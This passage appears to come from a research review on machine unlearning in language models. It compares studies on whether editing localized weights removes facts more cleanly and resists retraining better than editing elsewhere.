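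Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may also concentrate knowledge less than this artificial procedure does. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during the original training, which would be more reliable because nobody would have to estimate the location afterwards.

### Why the results differ

The favourable studies are consistent with the finding that many different edits can change a model's answers. Guo and colleagues could suppress the basketball answers by training the whole model, and MemFlex did well in the larger LACUNA model while changing the wrong weights. Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Their conclusions differ because Guo and colleagues tested another way of choosing components and held the edit to a stricter standard.

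Much of the apparent reduction in side effects from locating knowledge may come from changing less of the model. OracleGrad trains 15% of the eligible weights, and SimNPO restricted to a random 15% might also have preserved much of the larger model's general knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' basketball test, the four selections of equal size gave MMLU scores within about a point of each other.

Some layers seem riskier to edit than others, but the evidence is inconsistent. Lin and colleagues saw damage from editing the lowest layers of Llama models, while Guo and colleagues trained layers 2 to 8 of a similar Llama model without obvious harm. This may be because Guo and colleagues included ordinary text in the training loss, which can correct damage as it appears, whereas Lin and colleagues' basic method calculates each edit in a single step.

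The most plausible advantage of editing the right location is that the removal better resists retraining, because cancelling a fact elsewhere leaves it in the weights. The evidence is incomplete. Lee and colleagues compared the known location with a random one but did not retrain the models afterwards, while Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models but did not test a random location. The LACUNA models and the positions of the marked weights are public, so someone could now combine the two designs.

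Retraining is a threat mainly when attackers have the weights. A company whose attackers can only send requests should care more about whether forgetting carries over to inputs unlike those used in training. CrossInf is also meant to make forgetting carry over in this way. The closest evidence is Guo and colleagues' test of false sports, where the choice of components made a large difference. They found those components by studying how the models recall facts, and nobody has yet checked whether an influence score would select the same ones.
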